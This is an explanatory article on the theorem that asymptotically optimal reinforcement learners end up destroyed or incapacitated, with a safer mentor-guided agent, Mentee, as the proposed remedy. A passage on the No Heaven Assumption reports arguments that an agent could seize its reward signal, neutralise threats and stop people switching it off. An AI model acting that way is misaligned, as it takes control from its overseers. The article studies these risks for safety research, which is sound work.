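# Curiosity Killed the Cat: the proof that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated

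## What it means for a learner to become optimal eventually

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can learn, by trial and error, which actions bring reward. The program, or agent, does not know at first how its environment works, so it has to try actions whose results it cannot predict. This is called exploration, as opposed to exploitation, which means taking the action that looks best so far. Most theory in the field assumes that no exploratory mistake is permanent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped that assumption. They proved that, given one premise about its actual environment, an agent guaranteed to become optimal eventually in every computable environment will with probability 1 end up either destroyed or unable to bring about its own destruction.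 "Optimal eventually" is a weaker requirement than it sounds.

### Agents, environments and value

At each time step, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action after each possible history. An environment gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. The only restriction on the environment is that a computer program could calculate its probabilities to any desired precision. The environment may depend on the whole history and change its behaviour over time, and it never restarts.

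This covers far more than the small, repeating worlds of most textbook results. In one example from Cohen and colleagues, the reward is 0 unless the latest action is the word "prime" or "composite" and correctly describes the number of the current time step. Step numbers never repeat, so a method that relies on situations recurring won't work. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) observed in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that a chatbot faces a similar problem, because the person it is talking to never returns to an earlier state during a conversation.

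The agent cares about future reward, with less weight on the distant future. Write $\gamma_k$ for the weight on the reward $r_k$ at step $k$, and $\Gamma_t$ for the sum of all weights from step $t$ onward, which has to be finite. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, after the history $h_{<t}$, is then

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left(\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\middle|\, h_{<t}\right)$$

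The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward from now on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means the highest possible reward at every step with nonzero weight. Without the division by $\Gamma_t$, the value of every policy would shrink to 0 as the weights shrink, and any two policies would look equally good in the long run.

The effective horizon is the number of upcoming steps that contain all but a small fraction of the remaining weight. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, 99 per cent of the weight falls within the next 44 steps, whatever the agent's age. With other discount schedules, the horizon lengthens over time.

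### Traps

A robot vacuum cleaner that tries a new route and bumps into a chair leg loses a few seconds but can still reach every room. If the new route takes it over the top stair, it can never return to the upstairs rooms, because it cannot climb. The bottom of the staircase is a trap, meaning a situation from which the agent can never again reach some others, usually the rewarding ones.

Under the ergodicity assumption, the agent can get from every state to every other, so there are no traps. A learner in such a world can safely try anything, since it can always get back. Cohen and colleagues compare this with the common assumption that noise follows a bell curve. An algorithm based on the bell curve often does only slightly worse on real noise, but one based on ergodicity may fail catastrophically in a real environment because it doesn't account for catastrophes.

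### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Write $V^*_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ for the best value that any policy could attain in $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, introduced two standards for a learner that does not know which environment it faces. They worked with deterministic environments, and later authors carried the definitions over to probabilistic ones. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

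$$V^*_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the same holds for the gap averaged over all steps up to $t$. Such an agent can keep making serious errors forever, as long as the fraction of time it spends on them tends to zero.

A two-armed bandit, a choice between two levers with unknown odds, shows the difference between the weak and strong standards. In the version given by Cohen and colleagues, action 1 pays a reward of 1 with probability 2/3, and action 0 does so with probability 1/3. The best policy always takes action 1 and has value 2/3. Suppose an agent takes action 1 except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. This behaviour meets the weak standard because the exceptions become ever rarer. It fails the strong one because, at each exception, its value is below the best policy's by at least a fixed amount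 (about 0.033 with a discount factor of 0.9). An agent that takes action 0 at random, with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, meets the strong standard in this bandit. It still takes action 0 infinitely often, since the sum of $1/t$ is infinite.

Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from its present position. $V^*$ and $V^{\pi}$ are computed from the same history, so the gap between them doesn't include damage the agent has already done. Once the vacuum cleaner lies at the foot of the stairs, every policy does equally badly, so the gap is 0 and the machine counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter noticed this when they wrote the definitions, and thought it an unavoidable consequence of learning in non-ergodic environments.

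Regret is a stricter measure. It is the total reward the best informed policy would expect to collect from the first step onward, minus the total the learner expects to collect. If regret is sublinear, the average loss per step goes to 0. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), repeats an example of Hutter's which shows that no learner can guarantee sublinear regret in general. In one environment, taking action α first leads to reward 0 forever and taking β first leads to reward 1 forever. In another, the rewards are swapped. Whichever action an agent takes first, its regret after $m$ steps is $m$ in one of the two environments. Yet either first action is compatible with strong asymptotic optimality in both, because the agent's actions from the second step on don't affect its reward.

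Sublinear regret requires the assumption that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Agents designed for sublinear regret in ergodic environments were already well known to fall into traps in environments that have them. Cohen and colleagues consider their theorem more substantial than that result because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement, which does not count past mistakes against the agent.

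### Why AIXI stops exploring

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an idealised agent that no real computer could run. It begins with a prior that assigns a probability to every computable environment, with higher probabilities for those with shorter descriptions, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations come in. It then takes the action with the highest expected value, averaged over the environments its observations haven't ruled out. An agent that maximises expected reward under its own beliefs is Bayes-optimal. Such an agent explores only when it expects later reward to make up for any reward it gives up by exploring.

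Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. Orseau (2010) refuted this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, and the refutation extends to agents of the same design with any other fixed prior. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key step was showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They found this surprising because Bayesian agents are supposed to settle the trade-off between exploring and exploiting in a principled way.

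Cohen and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a small example. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 before some unknown step $i$, and 1 from that step on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 always giving 0, and $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$ to each possible value of $i$. The probability that action 1 gives 1 from the start ($i = 0$) is therefore 1/4. The discount factor is 0.9.

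If the agent never tries action 1, its value is 0.5. Suppose it tries action 1 once, at step 0, and keeps taking it if it gives a reward. With probability 1/4, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step. Otherwise it loses one step's reward and returns to action 0, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, so trying action 1 early is better than never trying it.

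Now suppose the agent tests action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This eliminates every $i$ up to 100, and by Bayes' rule the probability that action 1 never pays rises to 102/103. Even if action 1 pays at once in all the remaining cases, another test is worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455. Continuing with action 0 is worth 0.5, so the Bayes-optimal agent never tests again. (A failed test at step 9 would already be enough.) If action 1 in fact starts to pay at step 5,000, the agent goes on collecting 1/2 forever when it could have 1. The agent has calculated correctly, but it accepts a permanent loss in an environment it thinks unlikely.

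How much a Bayesian agent explores depends heavily on its prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed a "dogmatic" prior that can prevent exploration altogether. For any computable policy, they add to the agent's beliefs an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy but gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. This environment gets most of the prior weight. While the agent conforms, the environment makes exactly the same predictions as the agent's ordinary beliefs, so observations can't lower its probability. If that probability is 10/11, any deviation is worth at most 1/11, and the agent will conform as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but it may keep its initial beliefs about other actions indefinitely.

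### Agents that explore enough

To be asymptotically optimal, an agent has to keep testing possibilities it considers very unlikely. Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic policy can be asymptotically optimal in the strong sense, at least for computable discount schedules. In one environment, the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of "down", because each run loses a fixed amount of value. But in a second environment, identical up to that point, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The policy never makes that run, so it stays at least 1/4 below the best attainable value.

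Random exploration can solve this problem, because its probability can go to 0 while exploration still happens infinitely often. The obvious scheme, acting at random with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, is not good enough in general environments. Cohen and colleagues consider features of the environment that are visible only once every $2^t$ steps. Suppose that a lever works only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent explores at those steps with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1, so with probability 1 it explores at only finitely many of them, and it may miss them all. If the exploration rate declines more slowly, the same problem arises with even rarer events. A rate of $1/t$ also limits long experiments, because even two random steps in a row happen only finitely often. A constant rate avoids these problems but permanently lowers performance. AIQI, the constantly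 exploring agent in Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), therefore comes within a small margin of the optimum without converging to it.

The agents that succeed choose when to explore based on their uncertainty. In Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for one effective horizon as though that environment were the true one, and then draws again. The true environment never loses all its probability, so the agent keeps drawing it and keeps learning what the best policy yields. The agent also draws environments that overstate the available reward, and by acting on them it discovers that the reward is missing.

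Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that the expected gap in value goes to 0. This guarantee differs slightly from both of the standards above. The 2020 paper lists Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, though Leike and colleagues had left that question open. They showed that it fails the strong standard because, infinitely often, the agent continues an experiment that its current draw recommends even when the best move would be to turn back after the first step.

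BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, normally behaves like AIXI. At each decision it also calculates how much it could expect to learn, measured by the shift in its beliefs, if it only gathered information for one effective horizon. When that amount exceeds a threshold, it spends the whole horizon exploring. The threshold falls towards 0 over time, so the agent never permanently ignores a lasting source of information. If the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount to learn, and the bursts of exploration become rare enough for weak asymptotic optimality. The guarantee also requires the effective horizon to grow more slowly than time itself. If the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, a single burst takes up a fixed fraction of its life so far, and its average performance does not converge to optimal.

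Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, was the first agent shown to meet the strong standard in all computable environments. As Cohen and colleagues designed it in 2019, Inq considers "expeditions" of every length $m$, each chosen to be as informative as possible. The probability of taking the next step of an expedition is proportional to the expected information gain, with a cap of $1/(m^2(m+1))$ that keeps the total from exceeding 1. Inq decides again at every step, so to complete a ten-step expedition it must choose to continue ten separate times. This avoids the commitment that keeps Thompson sampling from meeting the strong standard. As the information runs out, the probability of exploring goes to 0, and by then Inq can predict the results of any course of action within its horizon. The proof requires that horizon to stay bounded, as it does with the usual geometric discounting.

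None of these methods gives the agent a reason to avoid traps. Leike and Hutter pointed out that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that, by its own beliefs, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An unexplored trap might always lead to high reward, and an agent that must eventually find every such reward has to enter the trap to check. Leike's thesis credits Toby Ord with framing the consequence as a dilemma in which an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

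## The theorem, its proof and the objections to its premises

Cohen and Hutter published the first version of their theorem in June 2020. In 2021 they revised the paper with Elliot Catt and added "or Incapacitated" to its title. The longer title is more accurate, because the proof shows only that the agent will be either destroyed or incapacitated.

### Events, opportunities and the No Heaven Assumption

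The theorem applies to any event, meaning any set of possible complete histories. An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to cause it. More exactly, there must be a situation that recurs forever and that a program can recognise from the history. There must also be a computable behaviour that, when followed from that situation for a fixed number of steps $k$, causes the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$, for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. Otherwise, the event is inaccessible.

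Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner ends up facing a staircase every evening. A strip of carpet usually stops its wheels, but if the robot drives forward for five steps, it has a 1 per cent chance of going over the edge. The fall is accessible as long as the robot keeps ending up there. If the owner installs a permanent gate, the fall becomes inaccessible.

The premise about the true environment, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption, is that

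$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) < 1 \quad \text{with probability 1,}$$

where $\mu$ is the true environment and $\pi$ is the agent's policy. In words, the agent's value eventually stays below some fixed level that is itself below 1.

By Theorem 1, if the true environment satisfies the No Heaven Assumption and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for any event $E$, with probability 1, either $E$ happens or $E$ becomes inaccessible. Theorem 2 is a slightly weaker version for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, in which either $E$ happens or the situations that offer a fixed chance of causing it stop taking up a lasting share of the agent's time.

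The paper's title comes from taking $E$ to be the agent's own destruction. If $E$ becomes inaccessible instead of happening, the agent counts as incapacitated. Destruction could mean that the agent receives only empty observations and no reward from some point on. For sceptics, Cohen and colleagues offer a definition based on a particular person's judgement. In principle, the wiring of that person's brain fixes the probability of each answer they would type at a terminal. Destruction could then be the set of histories at which the person, asked whether the agent seems destroyed, would answer yes with probability above 0.9. The theorem holds for either definition and for any other a reader prefers.

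### Why the agent must try everything

The proof depends mainly on a result that Cohen and colleagues call the Try Everything Lemma. It applies to any recognisable situation $C$ that occurs infinitely often, any deterministic computable behaviour, and any number of steps $m$. Under the No Heaven Assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, carry out that behaviour for $m$ steps in a row from situation $C$ infinitely often.

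The proof is by contradiction, and the one-step case contains the main idea. Suppose there is a positive probability that the agent tries the behaviour exactly 40 times in situation $C$ and then never again, although $C$ keeps recurring. We can define a second environment that gives observations and rewards with the same probabilities as the true one until the agent has made 41 tries, after which every reward is 1. A program can simulate this environment by simulating the true one and counting the tries, so the agent's guarantee covers it.

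An agent that stops at 40 tries can never distinguish the two environments. In the copy, it is one action away from maximal reward whenever $C$ occurs, so the best attainable value there is 1. The No Heaven Assumption keeps the agent's own value in the true environment below 1 by some fixed amount.

Its value in the copy could be a little higher, since an agent that acts at random may still have some chance of making the 41st try later. Along almost every history in which that try never comes, however, this chance shrinks to 0. (This is a consequence of Lévy's zero–one law, a standard theorem of probability.) The agent's value in the copy therefore also stays a fixed distance below 1, and the gap

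$$V^{*} - V^{\pi} = 1 - V^{\pi}$$

fails to go to 0. That contradicts strong asymptotic optimality in the copy, so the probability of stopping at exactly 40 tries must be 0.

The same argument works for any number in place of 40. For each $n$, a copy that gives the reward on try $n$ rules out stopping after $n-1$ tries. There are countably many values of $n$, and countably many events of probability 0 have combined probability 0, so the agent makes infinitely many tries with probability 1.

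The proof extends to longer behaviours by induction on $m$, the number of steps. By the induction hypothesis, the agent carries out the first $m-1$ steps infinitely often. Suppose it completes all $m$ steps only finitely many times. Then, in the copy of the environment that gives maximal reward after one more completion, the agent is infinitely often a single action away from that reward, which leads to the same contradiction as before.

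Even after a million failures, the next try might bring high reward forever. One author remembers wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have jumped. He thought flying was improbable and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous every day.

### From trying everything to destruction

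Suppose that destruction remains accessible infinitely often. Then some behaviour, started from some recurring situation, destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time. By the lemma, the agent carries out this behaviour infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues count only tries that do not overlap in time. Each one multiplies the agent's chance of survival by at most $1-\varepsilon$, so after $N$ tries that chance is at most

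$$(1-\varepsilon)^{N},$$

which goes to 0 as $N$ grows. Destruction therefore happens with probability 1 unless it becomes inaccessible.

If each try carries a 1 per cent risk, the vacuum cleaner has about a 50 per cent chance of surviving 69 tries, a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 and a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000.

The definition of accessibility requires a fixed risk because an agent can survive infinitely many risks if they shrink fast enough. If the first try carries a risk of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, the chance of surviving all of them is

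$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{7}{8} \times \tfrac{15}{16} \times \cdots \approx 0.29.$$

If these are the agent's only opportunities, the definition makes destruction inaccessible, because no single $\varepsilon$ works for all of them. An agent that survives would count as incapacitated even though every further try carries some danger.

### Worlds where physics changes tomorrow

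The agent's guarantee covers every computable environment. When Michael Cohen announced the result in a 2020 forum post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a commenter objected that these environments include universes where the laws of physics suddenly change tomorrow. The commenter argued that we know our laws will not change, so we can get optimal results without such exhaustive exploration.

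Cohen agreed that an optimal policy exists for the true environment and that one could follow it, but said we are only "pretty sure" the laws won't change. Under more realistic kinds of uncertainty, he argued, we still have to choose between destroying ourselves and giving up knowledge, along with potentially good policies. He compared this with slowing down some areas of science because of the vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some discoveries could by default devastate the civilisation that makes them.

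The objection is correct, but its scope is limited. The proof uses only the true environment and the copies that eventually reward the agent, so an agent whose designers can rule out those copies has no need to test them. But knowing that the laws are fixed isn't enough to make testing unnecessary. An agent's guarantee might cover only environments with finitely many states and unchanging rules, where the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. If there is an action the agent has never taken in a state it keeps revisiting, another environment in this class fits everything the agent has seen, but in that environment the action leads to maximal reward forever. By the same reasoning as in the lemma, the agent must take the action at least once, and it will be destroyed if the action is certain to destroy it.

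To skip a dangerous test safely, then, an agent needs knowledge about that particular action. Rohin Shah, who summarised the theorem for the research digest *Alignment Newsletter*, thought that agents could often have such knowledge. Once an agent has a good model of the world, it can explore where it is uncertain about the reward but confident that nothing irreversible will happen. Shah, for example, may not know whether he will like a new food, but he is quite sure that it won't kill him. This is a sensible way to explore, but it gives up the guarantee of asymptotic optimality, because an agent that explores this way never tests the actions it considers dangerous, including any that would have turned out well.

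Another commenter asked why the paper did not simply recommend Bayes-optimality, since AIXI may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen answered that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and staying safe better than an asymptotically optimal one does. He added that nobody can say in general whether it strikes the right balance, because almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior over all computable environments.

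### Agents that control their own reward

The proof needs the No Heaven Assumption because an agent that already receives nearly maximal reward has almost nothing to gain in the copies, so it could stop exploring and still be asymptotically optimal. Whether the assumption is realistic depends partly on whether an agent could take control of its own reward.

Two other papers that Cohen co-wrote describe how this could happen. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter argued that a reinforcement learner that took over the world and neutralised every threat to itself could intervene in how its reward is provided, and so get maximal reward for the rest of its lifetime. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues, contains a similar argument about an agent that understands how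 its own training works. Whenever the agent succeeded in the past, a high number appeared in a particular location in the computer's memory. If the agent could write to that location itself, it could get maximal reward at every time step, whether or not it did what people asked. It would also have reason to stop people from switching it off.

One can infer from these papers, which are about loss of human control, that such an agent could violate the No Heaven Assumption. If its value approached 1, Theorem 1 would no longer apply to it. However, any fixed shortfall in value is enough for the proof. Suppose that the agent has seized its reward signal, but a hardware fault gives it 0 instead of 1 on one randomly chosen step in every thousand. Its value is then 0.999, so the assumption still holds, and a strongly optimal agent must keep trying everything in case it can gain the missing 0.001.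 For the theorem not to apply, the agent would need control so secure that its expected shortfall approached zero, and it would have to survive its own exploration until then.

Cohen and colleagues add that the asymptotically optimal agents they examined try everything even if a heaven is accessible. This is plausible for Inq, because a high reward doesn't reduce how much the agent expects to learn. The assumption that no heaven is accessible is needed to prove the theorem for every asymptotically optimal agent, including ones nobody has designed yet.

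### What counts as incapacitated

The definition of "incapacitated" covers agents that are disabled or confined, but it also fits an agent in excellent condition that is very well protected. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that destruction could become inaccessible for esoteric reasons that have little to do with real incapacity. Their definition of destruction can also be too broad. If an agent starts a copy of itself on another machine and the original then stops receiving observations and reward, the original counts as destroyed, though on some theories of personal identity the agent has survived.

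Shah read the theorem as leaving two possibilities: either the agent is eventually destroyed, or its destruction becomes physically impossible, even by its own actions. He thought the second unlikely, so he expected destruction. This is a reasonable guess for a robot that will keep coming across staircases, roads and deep water. But the definition of incapacitation does not require physical impossibility, as the shrinking risks of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 show. And a program that can only print text, and runs on a computer that its text cannot affect, may never be able to destroy itself. It would be incapacitated in the technical sense but could still do its job.

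That protection covers only one event, but the theorem applies to all of them. If the same program is strongly asymptotically optimal and the No Heaven Assumption holds, it will eventually print every message of any given length in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose one of those messages, sent to a user in distress, has a fixed chance of leading to that user's death. Then, however well the agent's hardware is protected, a death happens with probability 1 unless such opportunities stop recurring.

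### A theorem without a date

"With probability 1" applies over an infinite future. The lemma guarantees infinitely many tries but doesn't limit how long the agent takes to make each one, and the recurring situation might arise only once a century.

The wait could be very long for Inq. In a ten-step expedition, each step has a probability of at most 1/1,100, so the chance of completing one on any given occasion is at most about 4 in $10^{31}$. Inq might perform the same ten actions for other reasons, but it could easily outlast the planet if such a sequence were the only way to destroy it.

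The theorem doesn't guarantee a long life either. Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that even an agent that destroys itself on the first step meets the strong standard of asymptotic optimality. For a machine that will run for ten years, it would be useful to know how many dangerous things it will try in that time and how risky each one is, but the theorem doesn't give either number.

### Does settling for nearly optimal help?

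Aiming for slightly less than the optimum can help an agent avoid the result only if its value already comes within the allowed shortfall of the maximum. Suppose an agent is guaranteed only that, in every computable environment, its value will eventually be within 0.1 of the best attainable. If its value in the true environment stays around 0.6, it could still attain 1 in the copies. That gap of 0.4 exceeds the allowed 0.1, so the proof of the lemma applies unchanged and the agent must try everything.

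AIQI, an agent that Kim and Lee proved to be optimal to within any chosen margin, can be checked more directly. It predicts the future reward that would follow each action, without building a model of the environment. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but with a fixed probability $\tau$ it picks one of its available actions uniformly at random.

What follows is a derivation from that definition and not one of Kim and Lee's own results. If the agent has $A$ actions available, it takes each of them with probability at least $\tau/A$ at every step, whatever has happened before. Its chance of carrying out any particular sequence of $m$ actions is therefore at least

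$$\left(\frac{\tau}{A}\right)^{m}$$

every time a given situation comes up. This number may be tiny but never shrinks, so in a situation that recurs forever the agent carries out the sequence infinitely often, with probability 1. AIQI thus tries everything, and it too ends up destroyed or incapacitated. The derivation doesn't use the No Heaven Assumption at all.

A small margin does make the process slower. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, Kim and Lee's theorem requires $\tau$ to be at most 0.001. With four actions and the largest permitted $\tau$, random exploration picks a particular action at least once in 4,000 steps on average, and a particular sequence of three about once in 64 billion attempts. If the situation came up every second, the agent would need about 2,000 years on average to take a given three-step sequence by chance. If a single action were fatal, the agent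 would take it after a little over an hour on average.

The derivation also matters for agents that people can build. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable agent can be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, so no real program satisfies the conditions of Theorem 1 exactly. But practical learning systems often explore by acting at random at a fixed rate, which is easy to program. Any program that does this indefinitely will try everything, whether or not it comes close to optimal.

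In the forum discussion, one commenter concluded that even weak asymptotic optimality is too strong a requirement, and asked what weaker guarantee could still be useful without falling back on maximising expected reward under the agent's own beliefs. The commenter suggested comparing the agent only with the best of some restricted class of algorithms, but could not find a suitable class, because even the algorithms with a reasonable running time include one that picks the best actions by luck. Cohen didn't think there was a good answer. His only suggestion was the guarantee at the end of his paper, which compares the agent with a mentor.

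## Leaving exploration to a mentor

In his forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen drew this lesson from the theorem: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He would have a person or some other trusted party explore on the agent's behalf.

Cohen and colleagues compare this with raising a child. For years, parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic in the ways that matter, so that she may break an arm but not her neck. By the time she is on her own, she should know enough to recognise every unknown that is too dangerous to investigate. Cohen thought that even a Bayes-optimal agent would benefit from such an upbringing, because parents can steer it towards situations where it learns a lot at little risk.

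The independent researcher Vanessa Kosoy has argued that people survive their own curiosity because parents, and later the accumulated knowledge of civilisation, guide them towards safe experiments. Humanity as a whole had no parents, and Kosoy suggests it survived because, for most of history, it was hard for one person to do irreparable damage to the whole species. In a discussion of another forum post, *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Kosoy argued that most actions that look reasonable have no major irreversible consequences. If so, an adviser who merely behaves sensibly could be enough to support an approximate guarantee.

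### How Mentee decides when to ask

Cohen and colleagues turned the idea into an agent called Mentee. At each step, Mentee either lets the mentor pick the action or takes the action that maximises expected reward under its own beliefs, as AIXI does. The mentor need not be good at earning reward, but people must be able to trust it not to cause the disaster they are worried about, so an agent that flies a plane needs a pilot as its mentor. The mentor could also be an existing program that people trust but would like to improve on.

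Mentee has beliefs about two things. It starts with a prior over all computable environments, and another over a list of policies that the mentor might be following. It updates its beliefs about the environment at every step, and its beliefs about the mentor only when the mentor acts. Its probability of deferring after the history $h_{<t}$ is

$$\beta(h_{<t}) = \sum_{m\ge 1} c_m \sum_{k=0}^{\min(m-1,\,t)} \min\left(1,\ \eta\,\frac{G_{m,k}}{m}\right), \qquad c_m = \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}$$

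Here $m$ is the length of a possible stretch of deferral, and $G_{m,k}$ is the amount of information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps under the mentor. Mentee measures information by how far its beliefs about the environment and the mentor would shift. Learning which of two equally likely hypotheses is true yields one bit. Dividing by $m$ gives a rate per step, and the constant $\eta$ sets how readily Mentee defers. The weights $c_m$ add up to at most 1 over all the terms, so $\beta$ is a valid probability. With $\eta = 0.1$, Mentee defers on about one step in ten if it expects one bit per step from stretches of every length, and on nearly every step if it expects ten or more.

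The terms with $k$ above 0 help Mentee complete a period of exploration once it has started. Suppose that the next ten steps under the mentor look informative. The same estimate counts again one step later with $k = 1$, then with $k = 2$, and so on, so the probability of deferring can't fall below the level set by that estimate until the ten steps are over, even if the first few turn out to be uninformative. Inq, the strongly optimal agent, uses almost the same formula but takes the informative actions itself.

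Expected information falls as an agent gains experience. For example, suppose a lever gives a reward with an unknown probability, and the agent initially considers every probability equally likely. The expected information from the first pull is 0.28 bits. After 50 wins and 50 losses, the expected information from the next pull is about 0.007 bits.

### Why Mentee eventually stops asking

Cohen and colleagues proved two theorems about Mentee. They assume that its effective horizon stays bounded, that the mentor's true policy is on Mentee's list, and that both priors have finite entropy, which means that Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. Theorem 3 states that $\beta(h_{<t}) \to 0$ with probability 1, so Mentee needs the mentor less and less. By Theorem 4, its value eventually at least matches the mentor's:

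$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\left[V^{\pi^M}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi^h}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\right] \ge 0 \quad \text{with probability 1,}$$

where $\pi^M$ is Mentee's policy, $\pi^h$ is the mentor's and $\mu$ is the true environment.

The first theorem holds because Mentee's initial uncertainty limits how much information it can expect to gain. Suppose that the part of the formula for stretches of $m$ steps exceeded some fixed level $\varepsilon$ on infinitely many occasions. On each of them, Mentee would complete the whole stretch with probability at least $\varepsilon^m$, and so would gain at least a fixed amount of information on average. Infinitely many occasions would then require infinite information, but Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite. For example, if that uncertainty is 1,000 bits and each occasion yields 0.01 bits, there can be at most 100,000 such occasions, averaged over the possibilities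 Mentee considers.

Once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict what would happen if the mentor took over. It can also predict the results of its own plan, because it keeps seeing them. Suppose the mentor's policy is worth 0.7 and Mentee keeps following plans worth 0.6. Mentee chose those plans because it rated them at least as high as the mentor's policy, so it must be overrating its own plan or underrating the mentor's policy by at least 0.05. Both errors eventually stay below 0.05, so this can happen only finitely often.

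An agent that always defers would match the mentor, but it would take up all of the mentor's time and could never do better, whereas Mentee sometimes can. Mentee is not asymptotically optimal, so the Try Everything Lemma doesn't apply to it. If the mentor doesn't favour an action and Mentee doesn't believe it is good, Mentee may never take it and so may miss a large reward.

### Safe exploration, unsafe exploitation

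Mentee's exploration is safe, but Cohen and colleagues state that the agent as a whole has no safety guarantee, because it may generalise badly and destroy itself while exploiting.

Suppose a mentor steers Mentee, a robot vacuum cleaner, around the upstairs rooms and always turns back at the staircase. Mentee learns that the mentor turns back there, but it has never seen what lies beyond the edge. If its prior makes a rewarding, dusty floor below seem likely enough, it will drive over the edge because that looks like the best plan.

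A human apprentice would probably take the mentor's avoidance of the stairs as a warning. Mentee can't, because its beliefs about the mentor are independent of its beliefs about the environment. Seeing which action the mentor chooses changes only Mentee's beliefs about the mentor. Its beliefs about the environment change only when it sees what happens after the action.

The mentor could instead block dangerous actions as they come up. Cohen and colleagues consider this better than Mentee when the mentor can recognise the danger, since it interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well. But they worry about complicated sequences of actions. A mentor may never carry out a disastrous sequence simply because it is unfamiliar, and may fail to recognise it for the same reason when the agent begins it.

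### An experiment with traps

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10×10 grid containing walls, reward dispensers and traps. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell held a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. The results are averages over 20 runs from one random seed, and several other seeds gave similar results.

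Mentee earned more reward than its own mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7 per cent of steps, give or take 2.5 percentage points. The mentor's random walk could lead Mentee to a dispenser, where Mentee could choose to stay. Deferring also lost Mentee some reward, because the mentor sometimes led it away from a dispenser and its approximate planning made it slow to return.

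The comparison depends heavily on the size of the penalty. With rewards of at most 1 and a penalty of 30, a single early fall in 20 runs is enough to make an agent's average negative. The mentor's behaviour was also easy to learn, because Mentee was built to assume that the mentor chose at random among some subset of the four directions in each cell, which is exactly what the mentor did.

The experiment hardly tests the danger of exploiting a wrong belief. Each agent began by assuming that any cell was equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. A one-in-four chance of losing 30 per step is an average loss of 7.5 per step, far more than any dispenser gives. When exploiting, Mentee therefore had a strong reason to stay on cells the mentor had already shown it. The same agent could do much worse in a world where unknown places looked attractive but were deadly. The experiment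 did not include a Bayesian agent without a mentor, which would probably have stayed near the start, safe but with little reward. Including one would have helped to separate the effect of the mentor from that of the cautious prior.

### Heaven or Hell

Theorem 4 also shares a weakness with asymptotic optimality. It compares Mentee with the mentor only from wherever Mentee has ended up, so it leaves out any damage Mentee has already done.

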